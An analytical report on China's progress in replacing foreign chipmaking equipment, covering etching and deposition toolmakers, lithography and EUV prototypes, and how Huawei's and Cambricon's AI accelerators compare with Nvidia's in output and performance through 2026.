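In 2019 Chinese toolmakers' share was under 3 per cent in etching and cleaning and 2 per cent in deposition. The figures are based on revenue that companies report to TechInsights, so they exclude tools that a group such as Huawei builds for its own use.

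Most of the gains are in less demanding products. In 2024 Chinese companies had less than 1 per cent of the market for atomic layer deposition tools, which build a film one layer of atoms at a time and matter most at 14nm and below. They are also weak in measurement and inspection tools, and a shortage of these held back SMIC's 7nm lines.

Chinese makers have done best in resist removal and cleaning, where analysts put self-sufficiency at roughly 50 per cent, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Dry resist stripping, one part of this category, is a small market. CSET values worldwide sales of these tools at about $300 million in 2024, against $18.5 billion for dry etching. The leading supplier is Mattson, an American company that became Chinese-owned when the investment firm Beijing E-Town acquired it in 2016.

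Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, sells etching, deposition and cleaning machines. Its revenue rose from about 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 22 billion in 2023, 30 billion in 2024 and 39.35 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Industry sources told Allen that about 18 per cent of Naura's revenue came from its battery and solar businesses rather than chip tools. Revenue at AMEC, which specialises in etching, grew from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 6.3 billion in 2023, 9.1 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion in 2025.

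This growth has been expensive. Naura's net profit fell by 1.8 per cent in 2025 because research spending rose by 47 per cent, and its gross margin fell from 42.9 to 40.1 per cent, partly because of the cost of validating new products. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found a similar pattern across the industry in the first half of 2026. Nine of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue, by 13.9 to 49.1 per cent, but most gross margins did not rise.

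Naura's etching tools have started to reach more advanced production. By the end of 2025 chipmakers were using them at 14nm, and two people told Reuters that Naura was testing them on SMIC's 7nm line. In these tests, a fab runs wafers through the new tool and checks whether the results match those of the machine it would replace. Naura also developed electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place, for machines that the American company Lam could no longer service.

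### The 50 per cent rule

In the months before December 2025, Chinese officials told companies seeking approval to build or expand fabs that at least half of their equipment must be Chinese-made, and that they must prove this with their procurement tenders. The government has not published the rule. Reuters learned of it from three people, and the industry ministry did not respond to its questions.

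Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make allowances when supply is tight. They also relax the requirement for advanced lines, because Chinese companies don't yet make all the tools those lines need. One source said that officials would like much more than half of the equipment to be domestic, and eventually all of it. Some chipmakers have set their own goals. The flash-memory maker YMTC aims for 70 per cent (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*), although its advanced products still depend on foreign equipment.

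It is unclear whether the rule counts tools by number or by value. If ijiwei's two figures for 2025 cover the same tools, the average foreign machine cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one. A fab could then buy half its tools from Chinese makers while spending only about 36 per cent of its equipment budget on them.

One of the people credited the rule with forcing Naura to improve quickly. But if officials only began to enforce the rule in 2025, it can't explain much of the industry's growth since 2022.

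### Lithography

China has replaced the least foreign equipment in lithography. Its main supplier, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), sold mostly i-line machines, which use 365-nanometre light and print only the coarse patterns of older chips. SMEE had only 4 per cent of the world i-line market in 2024. It also made some deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* (2025), by Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin.

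Chinese media had said that SMEE would deliver an immersion machine for 28nm chips by the end of 2023, but no chipmaker had confirmed having one by then. In October 2025 the Select Committee found that China had still not produced a commercially viable machine of this kind.

The 2015 roadmap had called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90nm lithography machines by 2020, and for domestic production of immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. China missed the 2025 deadline, though by then SMIC was testing an immersion machine made by Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the Shenzhen toolmaker SiCarrier.

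Huawei backs SiCarrier, and the Shenzhen government owns it through the same investment company that owns several of the fabs in Huawei's supply network. SiCarrier's subsidiaries make photoresist, etching tools, optics and lithography machines. The Select Committee reports that SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary, which values that subsidiary at about $11 billion.

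In July 2026 a person familiar with the matter told Potkin that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state company, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The company had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, so its machines may use some of SMEE's earlier work. A day earlier, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that an unnamed Shanghai company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) then reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines.

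If these accounts are right, China began production about a year after its deadline, a much shorter delay than many outsiders had expected. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts the news with a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. Five machines are too few to refute that forecast, since ASML makes about 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Twenty machines in 2027 would be much harder to reconcile with it if chipmakers used them for ordinary production.

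SMEE remains in business under its own name. In November 2026 it showed new lithography systems and claimed that more than 90 per cent of the key components in the chipmaking models were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That would protect it from further export controls, but the share of Chinese components does not show how finely or how fast the machines print.

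State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, which Reuters described as a surge in demand. The orders were worth about 850 million yuan ($120 million) in total, roughly half the price of one EUV machine. The average order was about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000. An advanced immersion machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of the orders must have been for parts, repairs or simple equipment. The total comes from public tenders and may leave out secret projects.

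### From prototype to production tool

A machine that prints a correct pattern once is still far from useful to a fab. JP Morgan's analysts wrote of Aishengna that what matters is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

Throughput is the number of wafers a machine exposes in an hour. Each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a source with a sixth of the power takes six times as long to deliver it. Low speed also limits the electron-beam machine that Hangzhou announced in 2025, which draws patterns point by point with a fine beam. Wentz and Lin consider it suitable for research and for making photomasks but much too slow for mass production. They add that local governments and companies have reason to exaggerate such breakthroughs because announcing them brings funding and recognition from Beijing.

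Overlay is how accurately each pattern lines up with those beneath it. At 7nm the gaps between the tightest wires are about 20 nanometres, so an error of 5 nanometres closes a quarter of the gap. A machine used for multiple exposures has to keep the error well below that on every wafer, even as its parts warm up and wear. Reliability matters because wafers pass through lithography dozens of times, and a machine that often stops for repairs holds up the whole line. Engineers find and fix most of these faults only by running the machine in a working fab, so SMIC's willingness to test Yuliangsheng's prototype was valuable.

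### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Potkin) reported that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

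An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors, and even the best reflect only about 70 per cent. After ten mirrors, less than 3 per cent of the light is left. Mirrors that reflected 65 per cent would deliver about half as much and roughly double the exposure time. The two people said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because the team had struggled to obtain anything like the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The team took other parts from old ASML machines or bought them second-hand.

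The light source may be another weakness. Asia Times reports that a system at the Harbin Institute of Technology produces about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's can deliver close to 600. A team under Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5 per cent. No public information shows whether the Shenzhen machine uses either design.

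The government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Commercial production would come later. ASML's customers made their first commercial EUV chips in 2019, 18 years after ASML built its first prototype. China may need much less time because it has working machines to copy and people who helped build them, but the 2028 and 2030 dates allow little time for setbacks.

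The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, criticised the story for relying heavily on unnamed sources and said it reflected Western anxiety, but Asia Times points out that it did not deny the laboratory existed. The objection to the sourcing has some force, since the description of the machine and both dates come from a few people whose reliability readers can't assess. But Potkin also drew on patent filings, recruitment notices and auction listings, which support the account of a large national effort. The prototype's existence is therefore more certain than its timetable. According to James, the prototype had still made no chips in August 2026.

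### Did the controls create the industry?

Critics often argue that the export controls created the competitors they were meant to hold back. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell make a version of this argument, noting that Chinese tools had only 10 to 15 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls tightened. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC had preferred American equipment and hardly gave Chinese toolmakers a chance until the restrictions left it no choice.

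Allen replies that China's self-sufficiency policy predates the export controls. The country's 2006 science plan already called for self-sufficiency in chips, and the 2015 roadmap set targets for individual tools. The Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Research spending at the eight largest listed toolmakers grew quickly before October 2022 and slightly less quickly afterwards. The controls also hurt these companies by cutting them off from American components and expertise.

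On the figures above, Chinese toolmakers' market share rose by nearly 3 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2023 and by 4.5 points a year from 2023 to 2025. This apparent acceleration doesn't settle the argument, because the figures come from different sources and stockpiling distorts them. A rush to buy foreign tools lowers the Chinese share, which then recovers when the rush ends, even if Chinese companies sell no more than before.

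In 2019, the chipmaker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but the US government had cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips the year before, and YMTC feared it could be next. Years of subsidies had largely failed to get chipmakers to try Chinese tools, but the threat of controls led YMTC to do so.

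The controls probably sped up replacement, mainly by giving existing toolmakers customers who were willing to test and improve their machines. But demand alone was not enough. China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, so its chipmakers have had a strong reason to want a domestic one, yet it is still the tool China is furthest from replacing.

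## How close did Chinese AI accelerators come to Nvidia's by 2025?

Huawei's best AI accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was on paper about a quarter slower than Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei probably shipped around 800,000 Ascends that year, which together had about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Nearly all of them used foreign memory, and many contained processor dies made in Taiwan.

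### The Ascend 910C

Huawei builds the 910C by joining two 910B dies in one package and surrounding them with HBM. This roughly doubles the processing power, but each finished chip uses twice as much wafer area. The table compares the 910C with the H100 and the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025. Most of the figures come from a 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap by the research group Epoch AI. They are peak values, which real programs rarely reach.

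| | Ascend 910C | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | about 750 | 989 | about 2,500 |
| 4-bit operations per second (trillions) | no native support | no native support | 13,500 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.2 | 3.35 | 8 |

With 16-bit numbers, the B300 is a little over three times as fast as the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire puts the gap at about five times. The paper uses the measure in the US export rules, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The B300 scores 54,000, based on its speed with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for running a model. The 910C scores about 12,000.

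Chinese companies couldn't legally buy either Nvidia chip in the table. The H20, the best Nvidia chip they could legally buy before Washington approved the H200 in December 2025, had only about a fifth of the 910C's processing power. Many still wanted the H20, which could move data to and from memory faster than the 910C and had software that Patel and colleagues considered far better.

The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's performance. CSIS explains that this figure is for inference, or running a finished model to answer requests. DeepSeek considered the chip unattractive for training, in which thousands of chips must exchange results for weeks and a single fault can stall the job. McGuire nevertheless uses the 60 per cent figure in an argument about training, where the 910C probably did worse.

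### Software and the 384-chip system

Most AI developers write for CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made code on which Nvidia and its customers have spent billions of dollars. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that even Huawei employees found it "difficult and unstable to use". When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

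Time and money can fix much of this. Google needed two to three years to see real benefits from moving its own work off Nvidia's chips, and CSIS's sources said DeepSeek expected Huawei's system to take years too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but will accept the extra cost of domestic chips when they can't get Western ones.

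Huawei compensated for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks to work as one machine, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in a single rack. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* (2025), Huawei's system has 1.7 times the computing power, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's. But it needs more than five times as many chips and draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* calculates that it uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

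Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, praise Huawei's engineering in networking, optics and software, and consider the system more advanced than Nvidia's rack on some measures.

Huawei's *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) claims that the system ran DeepSeek's R1 model more efficiently than Nvidia's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reports that the system generated 1.29 tokens (fragments of text) per second for each trillion operations per second of rated computing power. This measure favors Huawei's 910C chip because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip generates text, and the 910C has almost as much bandwidth as Nvidia's H100 but less computing power to divide by. A Huawei scientist said the company published the paper partly to build confidence in Chinese chips.

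### From wafers to chips

If SMIC had reached its target of 50,000 7nm wafers a month and used them all for Ascends, Huawei would have become a very large producer. CSIS's example works like this:

- 50,000 wafers with 80 dies each give 4 million dies a month.
- At a 20 per cent yield, 800,000 of them work.
- Each 910C needs two, so they are enough for 400,000 chips.
- About 75 per cent survive packaging, which leaves 300,000.

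That would be 3.6 million chips a year, or six from each wafer. Real output was far lower, partly because SMIC was probably making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month and needed some of them for other customers and for the 7nm chips in Huawei's phones, laptops and telecoms equipment.

Phones alone may have taken most of the capacity. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire put China's output of smartphone chips at more than 50 million a year. If these were all 7nm chips of 110 to 137 square millimetres, with a yield of 60 per cent, they would need roughly 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. Out of 20,000, that would leave 5,000 to 8,000 for AI chips, enough for about 360,000 to 580,000 910Cs a year. This estimate is rough, but it shows why total capacity is a poor guide to AI chip output. Patel and colleagues add that small phone processors made better business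 sense for SMIC than large, low-yield Ascend dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was also scarce. Patel and colleagues, who assumed much higher output from SMIC, thought it could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They expected Huawei to finish far fewer chips because it lacked enough HBM.

### Foreign dies and memory

Huawei also used shell companies to get TSMC to make Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in violation of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei received more than 2 million of these dies, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million.

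Both estimates are large relative to Huawei's shipments. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million to allow for packaging losses. If the higher estimate is right, TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years. SMIC made some of the dies, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

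Physical evidence supports the estimates. In October 2025 TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found dies made by TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

The memory came from a stockpile. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Washington planned to restrict HBM, four months before it did so, and Chinese buyers stocked up in the meantime. Patel and colleagues calculate that China obtained 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

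The 910C was a Chinese design that depended on imported parts, so Huawei's 2025 output was higher than China could have achieved alone. Memory is the clearest example, since the 2 million HBM stacks that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026 would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

### How many Ascends in 2025

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

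| Source | Chips in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | Official assessment, June 2025 |
| Sources cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Supply-chain model, including foreign dies and HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Estimate made in 2026 |

The higher figures look more credible because the research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China in 2025. Epoch AI's agreement with Patel and colleagues is weaker evidence, since its model starts from the same estimate of 13 million HBM stacks. The Commerce Department may have left out chips with TSMC dies, which would explain part of the difference.

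The choice matters for McGuire's comparison with Nvidia, which multiplies the number of chips by the computing power of each. McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. About 80 per cent were from its newest generation, Blackwell, which includes the B300, and the rest were from the H100's generation. The best Blackwell chip is about five times as powerful as a 910C and the earlier ones are closer to three times, so four is a reasonable average. An H100 is about 1.25 times as powerful as a 910C.

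Nvidia's output was therefore equivalent to about 15.5 million 910Cs (3.6 million × 4 plus 0.9 million × 1.25). McGuire's main case for Huawei is 400,000 chips, or 2.6 per cent of Nvidia's output, and the high case is 800,000, or 5.2 per cent. These percentages match the paper's "under 3 percent" and "about 5 percent".

Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 chips three months before McGuire called 800,000 double the highest public estimate. McGuire also cites their firm, SemiAnalysis, as expecting only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. The nearest figure in the original is 250,000 to 300,000, a forecast for 2026 based on memory from CXMT, so McGuire appears to have put it in the wrong year. McGuire's high case of 800,000 should therefore be close to the main one, though it assumes that every chip is a 910C. If 152,000 were 910Bs, which have half the computing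 power, Huawei's share would fall to about 4.7 per cent.

### Cambricon

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, did better on the stock market than Huawei's other smaller rivals. The US government put it on the Entity List in December 2022, which cut it off from TSMC and left it dependent on SMIC. Its business then changed quickly, according to its filings.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
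|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.73 | −1.26 |
| 2023 | 0.71 | −0.85 |
| 2024 | 1.17 | −0.45 |
| January–September 2025 | 4.61 | 1.61 |

Cambricon's five largest customers accounted for about 95 per cent of its sales in 2024. Patel and colleagues report that its chips were especially popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, that only about 20 per cent of its most advanced dies worked, and that more than half of its orders came from ByteDance. Cambricon disputed the report.

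Even 300,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips would not have changed the comparison with Nvidia much. The 590 has about 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. McGuire calculates that 300,000 of them would add 12 per cent to Huawei's computing power in the high case for 2025. By the same method, Google's own AI chips would add 34 per cent to Nvidia's.

Cambricon also had to compete with Huawei for wafers. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough influence with SMIC to limit how much capacity its domestic rivals received. Patel and colleagues expected this pressure to ease if Huawei moved production to its own fabs.

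### Was the gap closing?

McGuire argues that the gap was growing. The CFR paper compares the two companies' published plans and projects that Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027, up from about five times in 2025. McGuire gave a figure of 26 in the earlier ChinaTalk interview, so the multiple depends heavily on the chips and measures chosen, but both comparisons show the gap widening. Even if Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, McGuire expects its computing output to fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

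The CFR paper also notes that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, scores lower than the 910C, and suggests that SMIC may be struggling. Epoch AI offers a more convincing explanation. Huawei replaced two dies of about 665 square millimetres with two of about 400, probably to raise the yield. A 20 per cent yield on the older die implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate about 38 per cent of the smaller dies should work. A wafer would then provide about 55 good dies instead of 16.

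Each 950 has about two-thirds of the 910C's score, but at that defect rate a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice the total computing power of a wafer of 910Cs. The gain could be smaller because the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which may have more defects. The 950 also handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers directly, which makes it better suited to inference. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

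Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among those who thought China was catching up, and in autumn 2025 he called it "nanoseconds behind". He had a commercial reason to say so, because Nvidia wanted permission to sell better chips in China. McGuire was not neutral either, because he had worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, whose administration introduced the controls. Huawei's Ren Zhengfei told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that earlier worries about advanced chips had eased. In June, however, Ren told the People's Daily that Huawei's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones and that the company relied on linking its chips together.

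Sales in China are better evidence of progress. IDC estimates that Chinese suppliers sold about 41 per cent of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped there in 2025. Huang has said that Nvidia had 95 per cent of the market a few years earlier. But Washington had restricted Nvidia's best chips and Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the change doesn't show that buyers had come to prefer Chinese chips. IDC's figure also measures the number of cards rather than their computing power.

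Estimated output for 2026 fits McGuire's case better. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends that year, nearly double its 2025 total, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much more powerful chips. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei has brought parts of its roadmap forward, but they still think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

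Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 once the foreign HBM ran out, but Huawei did better than that. Epoch AI thinks Huawei got around much of the shortage by designing one version of the 950 for slower memory that Chinese companies could already make in quantity. Epoch attributes 750,000 of the year's chips to this version. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM.

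The scale of Huawei's own data centres also suggests a wide gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the power capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment. They calculate that the site holds the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), only one building was running at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of 19,000 H100s.

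This shows that Huawei can run around 100,000 of its chips on one campus. It is not fully independent evidence of how many chips Huawei makes, because Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's sales estimates to work out which Ascend chips were inside. One site also cannot represent China's total capacity.

The clearest progress since 2025 has been in inference software. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek still ran most of its work on Western hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December 2026 DeepSeek was handling substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for a reply to begin and then received about 138 tokens a second.

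Those speeds came under favourable conditions, because the system had already processed 97.2 per cent of the input and could reuse the results, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). Each card handled about 930,000 input tokens a second including reused ones, but only 26,000 new ones. DeepSeek's figures don't allow a direct comparison with Nvidia, but they show that Ascends could run a large commercial service less than two years after DeepSeek had judged that their software was years from ready.

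Training is harder to judge. The delivery company Meituan says it used 50,000 domestic accelerators to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can now train very large models, but the claim alone doesn't show how much longer the training took than it would have on Nvidia's chips.

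Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its Ascend AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for customers in China.
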